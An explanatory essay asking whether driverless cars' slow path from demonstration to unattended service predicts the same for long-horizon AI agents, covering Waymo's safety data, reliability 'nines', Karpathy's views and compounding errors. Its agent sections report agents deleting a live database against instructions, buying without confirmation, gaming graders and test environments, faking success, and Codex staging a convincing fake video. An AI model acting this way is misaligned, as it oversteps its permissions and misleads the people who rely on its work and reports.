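# Whether the slow arrival of driverless cars foretells the deployment of long-horizon AI agents

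## What happened to driverless cars, and what is an AI agent?

Cars that steered themselves impressed onlookers more than thirty years before any company sold the public rides with no human driver aboard. AI agents are AI systems that now carry out long computer tasks on their own. Do they face a similar wait between a convincing demonstration and a service that people can leave unattended?

Researchers who expect such a wait base their argument on reliability, meaning how rarely a system fails over many attempts, rather than what it can do at its best. Judging their argument requires knowing something about both technologies, and driverless cars have the longer record.

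### From demonstration to paid rides

Carnegie Mellon University began its Navlab project in the mid-1980s, putting cameras and computers into vans so the vans could follow a road by themselves. By the end of the decade Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student there, had trained a small neural network to steer one of them from camera images. In 1995 he and a colleague, Todd Jochem, took a later Navlab car from Pittsburgh to San Diego. The computer steered for 98.2% of the roughly 2,850 miles. The two men steered for the other fifty miles or so, and worked the accelerator and brake throughout.

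Google started its driverless car project in 2009, after university teams had shown in US government races that cars could drive themselves across a desert and through a mock town. By about 2014, a guest could ride in one of Google's cars around the company's part of California and see nothing go wrong. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who later became head of AI at Tesla, has recalled one such ride.

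A driverless car that isn't ready for use can still easily complete a ride without a fault. Google reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its test cars drove about 424,000 miles on the state's public roads between September 2014 and November 2015. The software detected a failure or the test driver took over for safety 341 times, or about once every 1,240 miles. At that rate, a ten-mile ride had a better than 99% chance of passing without such an event, while a taxi covering 50,000 miles a year would have had about forty a year.

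Executives nonetheless thought the product was close. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. General Motors planned to open a robotaxi service in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise. In April 2019 Musk forecast more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of this happened on schedule. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was not watching the road. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

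Google's project, which became the separate company Waymo in 2016, did eventually launch a public driverless service. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lists the launch dates: Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited start in Austin in 2024. The Phoenix service opened eleven years after the project began, and about six years separate it from the near-perfect rides.

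Cruise also reached San Francisco, but its driverless service there ended within weeks of one accident. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and began pulling over to the side of the road, which its designers had meant as the safe default. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about twenty feet. On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, judging the cars unsafe for the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise lost its service because of what its car did after the first impact, which another driver had caused,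 and because the regulator no longer trusted what the company told it.

### Driver assistance, driverless operation and the operating domain

The history of driverless cars is easier to follow if cars that help a driver are kept separate from cars that replace one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) explains the upper levels of a driving automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering society. At Level 2, which includes systems on general sale such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, a person must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the person may stop supervising in specified conditions but must sit in the driver's seat and respond when the system requests it. Very few Level 3 cars exist. A Level 4 system does all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 system would drive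 anywhere, in any conditions, but nobody has built one.

Supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous because it nearly always drives correctly, so drivers' attention fades, and many come to trust the system more than they should.

Driverless cars reached the public by operating only under certain conditions. Engineers call those conditions the operating domain, meaning the places, weather, roads or kinds of task a company restricts a system to. Waymo picked areas where its cars already drove well enough rather than wait for a car that could drive everywhere. It kept the cars inside those areas and enlarged the areas as the evidence accumulated.

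Waymo still opens cities in stages. On 1 September 2026 it launched its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up and that the company was letting riders in gradually. Six weeks later, Waymo opened San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio, including San Antonio's airport, to anyone with the app (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). That announcement did not include Denver.

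A domain can also shrink, as it did when Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, before beginning to put them back at the end of July. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, traced the effect in data from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in the state. Weekly rides there fell from about 315,000 in June to an average of around 288,000 in July and August, then rose to about 357,000 in September. Hubbard thinks the pause accounts for the dip, though his main evidence is the timing. The pause shows that Waymo could withdraw its cars from one kind of road while continuing the rest of its service.

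The same regulator approved a large extension in mid-August, across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo's filing therefore lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. Hubbard interprets the list as showing where Waymo intends to operate, because the public version of the filing hides how many trips took place in each tract.

### The service in late 2026

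By the end of October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and planned to enter London and Tokyo, among other places, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Counts differ slightly depending on what is considered a city. At the start of September, Compton counted 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas.

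Waymo grew slowly at first and then quickly. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by March 2026, when it served ten cities, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report. In September 2026 it gave 357,000 rides a week in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 but, according to Herger, does not disclose the exact current number.

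Distance matters more than rides for judging safety. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles with no one at the wheel, during which its cars had two collisions of the kind that drivers report to the police. By Waymo's count, the total through June 2026 was 271.3 million miles. The company compares its crashes over that distance, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, a reduction of 95%. That last comparison is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

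Waymo made these calculations itself and discloses most of their limits. The human benchmark leaves out freeways. The injury figure includes an upward correction for human crashes not reported to the police, based on a national estimate that may not fit each city. All 271.3 million miles come from five areas (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), so the comparison doesn't cover Denver or Tampa.

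IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still large difference. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with the federal road-safety agency from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes. They judged that an ordinary person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

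The two analyses differ on individual cities. IIHS found a modest advantage for Waymo in San Francisco, 35%, and none in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's count of injury crashes shows a 90% reduction in San Francisco, one of its largest. The analyses use different outcomes and years, and Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, so the gap doesn't prove that either is wrong. It does suggest treating any single percentage as approximate. Both analyses support the conclusion that driverless cars, within their domain, now crash less than people do.

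Tesla began driverless operation much later. It opened a ride service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to watch the driving. In July Musk said the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, but it fell far short. He didn't announce the first rides without a monitor until January 2026, according to news reports collected in Off the Kuff's *Tesla sort of removes safety monitors from its robotaxis*; on the same day he called self-driving cars "essentially a solved problem". At that point, only a few cars in a larger monitored fleet ran without monitors. Onlookers filmed another Tesla following one of them, and BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* notes that nobody had officially confirmed the second car's purpose.

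By August, Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to run without monitors, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. On 3 September, Tesla claimed more than a million miles with no monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. That is rapid growth from a small base, and Waymo passed the same mark in early 2023. A million miles is also too few to establish much about safety. At the rates in Waymo's table, human drivers would have about four injury crashes in that distance, and a serious one only once in about five million miles.

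Driverless rides are not yet a profitable business either. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns Waymo and reports its results within Other Bets, a division that also sells internet connections. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that the division took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year before. Waymo is also still small beside ordinary ride-hailing. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, when Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips.

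### The people behind the cars

A driverless car has no human driver on board, but remote staff can advise or direct it when its software is unsure, for instance at an unusual road closure. This is called remote assistance. In February 2026 Edward J. Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they provide it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can offer information or a suggestion, and that the truck's software acts on it only if it finds a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If no one answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

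Waymo described a similar arrangement in its own letter to the senator, which he published with Interiano's. Its agents answer questions sent by the software rather than watching cars continuously. An agent answers within seconds and returns to a common pool, and most of the time the software has resolved the matter before the answer arrives. Waymo stated in February that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though not every vehicle is on the road at once, and the company withheld its exact ratio as confidential. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars and have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

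Tesla gives its remote staff more power, letting them take direct control of a car as a last resort to move it out of a bad position. They can do this only from a near standstill and at no more than 10 miles an hour. Tesla did not tell the senator how many operators it has, so outsiders can't work out the ratio of operators to cars. Waymo has a tool that lets a remote worker prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the company wrote that no one had used it outside training.

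*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for declining to say how often their cars need remote help. It also casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software would ignore bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent.

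The California data have since supplied part of the missing answer. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, or 4.9 per thousand miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. Waymo had told the senator that requests per mile had fallen materially over time and that it expected them to keep falling. The flat rate and Waymo's claim can both be true, since two quarters is a short period and "stop" is a narrower category than "request". But the remote staff's workload grew with the mileage over the summer, and 47.9% of that mileage carried no rider.

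### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands), a web browser or a database. A chatbot writes an answer, and a person reads it and decides what to do. Both may use the same language model, but the software around it differs. After a person gives an agent a goal, the model proposes an action, and the software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the goal has been met or the agent reaches a limit on time or money.

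An agent asked to fix a bug in a program might search the code for the likely cause, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit two files, run the tests, find that the edit has broken something else, revise it and submit the change. Each step depends on the earlier ones. A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours or days.

Per-step review means that a person checks each output or action before it takes effect. Chatbots have it by default, because nothing happens until the reader does something. With agents, it is optional. A programmer who sets a coding agent to request approval before every command is much like a driver using Level 2 assistance, who gets bored supervising a machine that is usually right. The programmer can instead let the agent run and look at the result afterwards. The comparison with driverless cars concerns this second arrangement,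 which is closer to Level 4.

| | Chatbot | AI agent | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The person who reads the answer | The software, through a terminal, browser, database or other tool | The software, through steering, brakes and accelerator |
| Who checks before the effect | The reader | A person at each action under per-step review; otherwise often no one until the run ends | No one for ordinary driving; remote staff answer occasional questions |
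| How long a run lasts | Usually seconds or minutes per answer | From minutes to many hours | One ride, usually a few miles, repeated all day |
| What an error does | Misleads the reader, who may notice before acting | Changes files, sends messages or spends money; later steps may build on the mistake | Ranges from a delay to a collision within seconds |

One measure of reliability that comes up often in this debate is an agent's time horizon, the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, popularised the measure. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each task in a set, have the agent attempt them all, and fit a curve of the agent's success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

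A time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the agent itself may finish much sooner. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours fails about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, and its 80% horizon is shorter. Time horizons have lengthened fast in recent years, but a success rate of 50% or 80% is still far too low for a taxi.

Engineers measure higher success rates in nines. One nine of reliability is 90% success, two nines are 99%, and three are 99.9%, so each additional nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. If *p* is the probability of failure, the number of nines is −log₁₀ *p*.

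A count of nines means little without a definition of failure and the length of the task. In California in the third quarter of 2026, the average Waymo ride with a passenger aboard was 4.25 miles. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about one ride in 350,000 of that length would involve an injury crash, which is more than five nines of reliability. At 4.9 remote-assistance stops per thousand miles, about one in fifty would need human help, which is fewer than two nines. Both results are rough, because the two rates come from different periods and places and the second calculation assumes that stops are spread evenly over miles with and without passengers. Waymo could remove the driver even though its cars needed help this often, because a car that needs help can usually wait for it and about 70 people were on duty to provide it.

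## Why might agents repeat the history of driverless cars?

A Waymo car that needs help can usually stop and wait for a person, but an agent working in a company's database may delete the wrong records before anyone looks. Engineers who expect a long wait for unattended agents start their argument from this difference.

1. Agents act before anyone checks what they are doing.
2. Some of their failures are very costly.
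3. A convincing demonstration shows only the first nine of reliability, about 90% success.
4. Each further nine takes about as much work as the one before.
5. So agents that people can usefully leave alone will arrive years after the demonstrations that made them look ready.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made this case at length in an October 2025 interview and has since changed his mind about part of it. Other engineers and researchers have argued parts of the case, some using data and some only from experience.

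### Acting before anyone checks

Chatbots also make mistakes, but the public adopted them without a comparable wait because a person reads each answer before acting on it. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former adviser to the US road-safety agency contrasts language models, which may produce nonsense, with driverless cars, which can kill.

Readers can protect themselves only against mistakes they can recognise. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A shopkeeper who asks because she doesn't know the law is unlikely to spot a wrong answer. Still, the advice does no harm until she follows it, and she has time to ask someone else first.

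Agents remove that pause. Rabanser and colleagues also cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a business's live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without its user's confirmation.

An agent's mistakes can also take longer to surface. One small early error can gradually lead a long-running agent into unsafe behavior, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), and people then struggle to trace the harm to its cause. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) calls such failures "stateful" because they leave behind altered files or records that the agent's later steps start from.

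How often agents act unchecked depends on the people who deploy them. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane that would let agents act mostly unchecked. When a company's software breaks at night, an engineer on call normally responds first. Tane would give that job to an agent, which would investigate, repair what it could and wake a person only when it got stuck. He has founded a company on the idea, but he doubts that most teams will adopt it. A firm can always make the first premise false by reviewing every action, but it then loses much of the time it hoped to save.

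### The first nine and the ones after it

A successful demonstration proves little about an agent's reliability, just as a faultless ride proved little about a driverless car's. An agent that fails once in ten attempts will still complete three demonstrations in a row about 73% of the time, and when it does, the audience cannot distinguish it from one that fails once in a thousand. A tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be that confident that it is below 0.1%.

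On very long tasks, agents had not reached even the first nine, 90% reliability, by June 2026. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 20 tasks so long that an average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. They often failed because they checked their own work poorly, declared a task impossible or stopped too early. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the test environment or the grading program rather than do the work as intended. The set of tasks is small, and the success rate may already be out of date because newer models have appeared since.

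Agents that carry out AI research show a related weakness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that they sometimes reached competitive solutions but did not consistently repeat their best work.

The premise that each step in reliability takes equal work comes mostly from people who have built dependable systems. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, applies it to both cars and coding agents. He thinks people see a technology that is 90% reliable and assume that the last 10% will take a tenth of the time and money already spent. In his experience, going from 90% to 99% is as hard as reaching 90% was, and going from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard.

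If he is right, the second nine adds nine percentage points of success and the third adds only 0.9 for the same work. Progress then seems to stall on a chart of percentages, even though each nine cuts failures tenfold. Gorman goes further and describes effort rising exponentially towards a wall at 100%. Equal work per nine is a milder claim, since the work for three more nines would cut failures a thousandfold. Whether the work per nine stays level or grows matters a great deal for agents. Gorman supports his view with his own experience and an older graph of the cost of removing software defects.

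He also reaches an unusual conclusion, that full autonomy might be achievable but not worth paying for. He suspects that beyond some length of task, the checks that keep an agent reliable will cost more than the extra autonomy earns, so the cheapest arrangement will keep a person involved.

Driverless cars suggest what kinds of failures engineers must fix to reach the later nines of reliability. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 after repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, Semafor reported that October. Google's guests had taken their faultless rides more than ten years earlier.

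### Average and worst-case performance

An earlier form of the argument appeared in 2022, when driverless cars looked stuck and other kinds of AI were improving quickly. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributed the difference to what each field had to achieve. Researchers score most AI systems on average performance. The best programs for reading handwritten digits get about 99.9% right on a standard test of 10,000 images. A handful of those images are ambiguous, so the test can't usefully measure higher accuracy.

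Driving requires good performance at the worst moments. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, then by one estimate people make a fatal decision about once in ten billion, which is ten nines of reliability. Redwood Research, which was then working on worst-case behaviour, had reached 99.997% with its text models, or between four and five nines.

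The author had encountered the problem while working on an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs. The language model was not allowed to write its own replies, and people had to approve every spoken line in advance.

The figure of ten nines rests on numbers the author called rough and on an assumption of 100 decisions a mile. At one decision a mile, the same death rate gives eight nines. Commenters raised a stronger objection, which is that a driver can usually correct a bad decision with the next one, so very few decisions are matters of life and death. Others noted that engineers have long designed roads and vehicles around people's mistakes. The low death rate therefore depends on drivers, cars and roads together, and each decision can be far less reliable than ten nines. Tests, backups and spending limits could support agents in a similar way, as long as someone can undo the agents'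 mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measure how dependable agents are separately from their average performance. One agent might always succeed at half of its tasks and always fail at the rest, while another has an even chance at every task. Both score 50% on average, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first agent and can't rely on the second for any. To distinguish them, the researchers run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, calculate (2*p* − 1)² and average the results over all tasks. The first agent gets 1 on this measure and the second gets 0.

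One study of agent reliability tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The study measured harm separately and left it out of the overall reliability score, because a good average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

An agent can also do harm in a run that is graded as a success. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covers 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In some runs that counted as solved, the agent had deleted data, corrupted a system or faked its success.

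In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that introduced a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the software working before one particular change and failing after it. When Luu repeated the test by hand, he found that Codex had staged the video in an artificial browser environment. Codex's next answer was correct. Because Luu checked its work, Codex was useful to him despite being unreliable. He judged that it had saved him a great deal of time, and he went on to use agents more.

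### The Karpathy interview

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why he expected a decade of agents when others were announcing the year of agents. Karpathy first answered that companies could not yet use agents as they would use an employee or an intern because "they just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, used computers badly and could not retain what people told them. His ten-year estimate was an intuition, formed over about 15 years of watching other people's predictions about AI.

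Karpathy made his argument from reliability later, when Patel asked why driverless cars had taken so long. He said that some jobs have a large gap between demonstration and product, especially where the consequences of failure are too severe. A perfect ride in about 2014 had made him think the technology was very close. He called what followed a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability, as in going from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work.

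Karpathy said that during his five years or so at Tesla, the team got through perhaps two or three nines of reliability, or about two years for each. At that pace, an agent would need roughly seven to ten years to gain the four nines between 90% and 99.999%. Karpathy did not make this calculation himself, and he was unsure of his count. The calculation also assumes that the same amount of work always takes the same amount of time, but a bigger team, more computing power or help from AI could change that.

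Karpathy thought that programming carries the same risks as driving when it produces production code, which is software that real users depend on. One mistake can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible harm "almost unbounded". He made an exception for vibe coding, in which people casually let an AI system write software and little depends on the result.

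Patel objected, suggesting that much of the work on driverless cars went into perceiving the world reliably and handling unfamiliar situations. Language models now get a good deal of common sense from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from an enormous body of text. Giving a model a new kind of work might therefore be like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

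Karpathy accepted only part of this. He agreed that language models are more general than driving software, but he thought they still made too many mistakes and had too many gaps for anyone to assume that common sense came without further work. Whether he is right matters because Waymo took eleven years to open its first city, Phoenix, to the public, but only about six more to add fourteen others. Patel's comparison is fair if agents are already where Waymo was after Phoenix, but if they are where it was in 2014, most of the wait is still ahead.

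Patel also pointed out that a car has to react almost instantly, which restricts the size of the model that can drive it. An agent doing office work can take longer and use a much larger model. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, though he expected practical limits on response time once companies ran these agents at scale. The extra time could make each extra nine of reliability easier to achieve, because an agent can use it to check its work.

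Patel's last objection was that adding a robotaxi requires building another car, whereas running another copy of a model costs little. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", and expected software to adapt much faster.

That is a large concession, but it mostly affects what happens once an agent is good enough. Cheap copying helps a reliable agent spread quickly, but it doesn't improve reliability. It also creates more opportunities for failure. Earlier in the conversation, Patel had estimated that a human driver makes a mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and observed that an agent producing code constantly would get through the equivalent of seven years much sooner. A thousand copies working in parallel would get through it in less than three days.

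Karpathy also rejected the idea that driverless cars were finished. He called Waymo's deployment small and uneconomical, and suspected that its remote staff did more than the public realised. He admitted that he was guessing about how Waymo worked, and the company later described its remote staff as doing less than he suspected. He expected agents to have an equivalent of those workers, and to face unsettled legal and insurance questions and some form of public resistance, like the traffic cones people have put on Waymo cars.

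### Adoption as a separate cause of delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability measurements, expect a slow rollout for broader reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing new methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products each happen at a different speed, and they expect large economic effects to take decades.

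Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use driverless cars as an example of slow product development. According to Prospect magazine's summary of their case, the cars took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. They also cite hospital software for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often fails in real use. Narayanan has also used the phrase "capability-reliability gap" in slides about why tests of models don't reveal whether products are useful. He notes that an AI system can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

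Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a wait even if a laboratory produced a near-perfect agent tomorrow, because companies would still have to build products around it and reorganise their work. This version of the argument therefore doesn't depend on each extra nine of reliability taking the same effort. The two also don't assume that every field will move at the pace of cars. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they hold that safety works differently in different fields.

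### What Karpathy changed his mind about

Within three months of the interview, Karpathy had handed most of his coding to agents. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions reversed. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reported his account in January 2026. He thought agents, particularly Claude and Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", and he called the shift the biggest change to his coding in about two decades.

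Karpathy made a stronger statement in February, reproduced in Willison (2026), a programmer's blog. He wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". His example, described in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a dashboard for analysing video. He typed the task in plain English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it met and delivered a finished result. He said the task would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

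Karpathy did change his mind, though headlines have exaggerated how much. Even in October, he called coding agents "extremely impressive" and used them daily. He later withdrew his judgement that they don't work, at least for programming. He had expected the missing capabilities to take about a decade, but he came to think that much of the gap in coding had closed within months. Citing only his October timeline now leaves out this change.

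None of these statements retracts the march of nines. The 80% is the share of his coding that he gave to agents, not their success rate. The dashboard was a weekend project, close to the casual programming he had exempted in October, and he had said that this kind of evidence, a single impressive result, left him unimpressed.

He still supervised the agents. In January he advised anyone whose code matters to watch them "like a hawk", because they made subtle conceptual errors and built on wrong assumptions without checking them. In February he described the programmer's job as assigning tasks to agents, managing them and reviewing their work. This is closer to Level 2 assistance than to a driverless ride, so his experience shows that supervised agents had become very useful, but not whether they could work unsupervised.

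### One precedent

The argument generalises from a single technology, which people chose because it was late. Karpathy's own career also includes a different pattern. At OpenAI he worked on an early agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It failed, and he now thinks nobody should have attempted it before there were language models to build it on. Once there were, computer-using agents improved quickly. He told Patel that sudden shifts had transformed the field two or three times during his career and that he expected more. That history is hard to reconcile with the claim that every nine takes equal work, since one new method could add several nines at once or reduce the work needed for each.

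The length of the delay also depends on when the count starts and ends. Waymo's public service in Phoenix came 34 years after Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle of 1986 but only six years after the 2014 rides. Karpathy would end the count later, because he considers self-driving finished only when people no longer need to get a driver's licence. The delay could therefore be anything from six years to more than forty, so the precedent can't be used to predict when unattended agents will arrive, even if it makes some delay more likely.

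Driverless cars did arrive, however, so the precedent suggests that agents will be late but gives no reason to think they will never work. It also suggests that they will first work alone in a restricted domain, and programming is an obvious candidate. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy observed in April 2026 that AI had improved most in fields such as code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He said that the best version of Codex could by then spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire codebase.

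Part of the delay also came from a choice about how safe the cars had to be before release. A 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, cited by Semafor, estimated that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting for much better ones. Customers may likewise accept an agent that sorts files correctly 99% of the time but demand much higher reliability before letting one move money.

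### Which premises evidence can settle

| Claim | Can evidence settle it? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act before anyone checks | Yes, for each product and workplace | How often a person approves an action before it takes effect |
| Some failures are very costly | Largely; how much risk to accept remains a judgement | Losses from real incidents, including rare and severe ones |
| A demonstration shows only the first nine | Yes | Hundreds or thousands of repeated runs, with a count of any harm done along the way |
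| Each further nine takes about as much work as the last | In principle | Failure rates over several years, set against the staff, money and computing power that went into lowering them |
| Useful autonomy comes years after the demonstration | Only in time, and only if people first agree what counts as each | The dates on which agents begin particular kinds of work without review |

The claim about equal work matters most for the timetable and has the least data to support it. Karpathy, Gorman and the 2022 post all base it on experience, and none gives a series of failure rates with the effort each took to reach. Figures on the speed of improvement are easier to find. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that the best 50% time horizon on a set of mostly software tasks had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Some data suggested a similar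 rate of improvement in self-driving, from a lower level of performance, though the report described that evidence as less robust.

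## Do an agent's errors compound over a long task?

If any single mistake ruins a task, an agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will fail a 69-step task more often than not. Some agents already run for 200 steps. How reliable an agent must be on each step therefore depends heavily on whether it repairs its mistakes or builds on them.

### Independent steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *n* steps of a task right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 75% for 28 steps, just under 50% for 69 and 13% for 200. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the 69-step figure only as a baseline. The formula assumes that the steps are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next, and that the agent never recovers, so one wrong step means a failed task. If the steps affect one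 another, the true success rate could be higher or lower than the formula gives, while recovery can only raise it.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to calculate how long a task an agent can finish at a required success rate. If *s* is that rate and *p* is the agent's reliability per step, the length is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a 50% success rate, an agent that is 99% reliable per step can manage about 69 steps, one that is 99.9% reliable about 690, and one that is 99.99% reliable about 6,900.

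Each extra nine of accuracy per step makes the feasible task ten times longer. If Karpathy is right that every nine takes the same amount of work, that amount of work will keep multiplying task length by ten, even when accuracy on a single step seems to have stopped improving. People have also used the formula to argue the opposite. Sinha and colleagues note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, where he wrote on a slide that language models that write one token at a time are doomed.

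### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Engineers who taught computers to drive found that one error made the next more likely, which is worse than if errors were independent. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert, as Pomerleau's early steering network did at Carnegie Mellon. The program practises only in situations the expert got into. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car heading for the verge. Once a small error makes the car drift, the program faces a situation it has rarely if ever practised, so it is more likely to make another error and drift further.

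*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly errors can compound. Suppose a program errs with probability ε in the situations that an expert meets. Over *T* steps, it would make about *T*ε mistakes if errors didn't affect one another, but it can make up to *T*²ε if each error can cause more errors for the rest of the run. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, those figures are 0.1 and 10. The second is an upper limit, but on some problems mistakes do grow with the square of the run's length.

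DAgger, a remedy for compounding errors, lets the program act for itself and records the situations it gets into. An expert then supplies the right action for each one, and the program trains on the enlarged set of examples. After several rounds, it has practised recovering from its own mistakes. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

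With this training, mistakes add at most roughly *uT*ε to the cost of a run, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. An expert can bring a drifting car back within a few steps, so *u* is small and the added cost grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If even an expert could not repair the damage, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than it was without practice at recovery.

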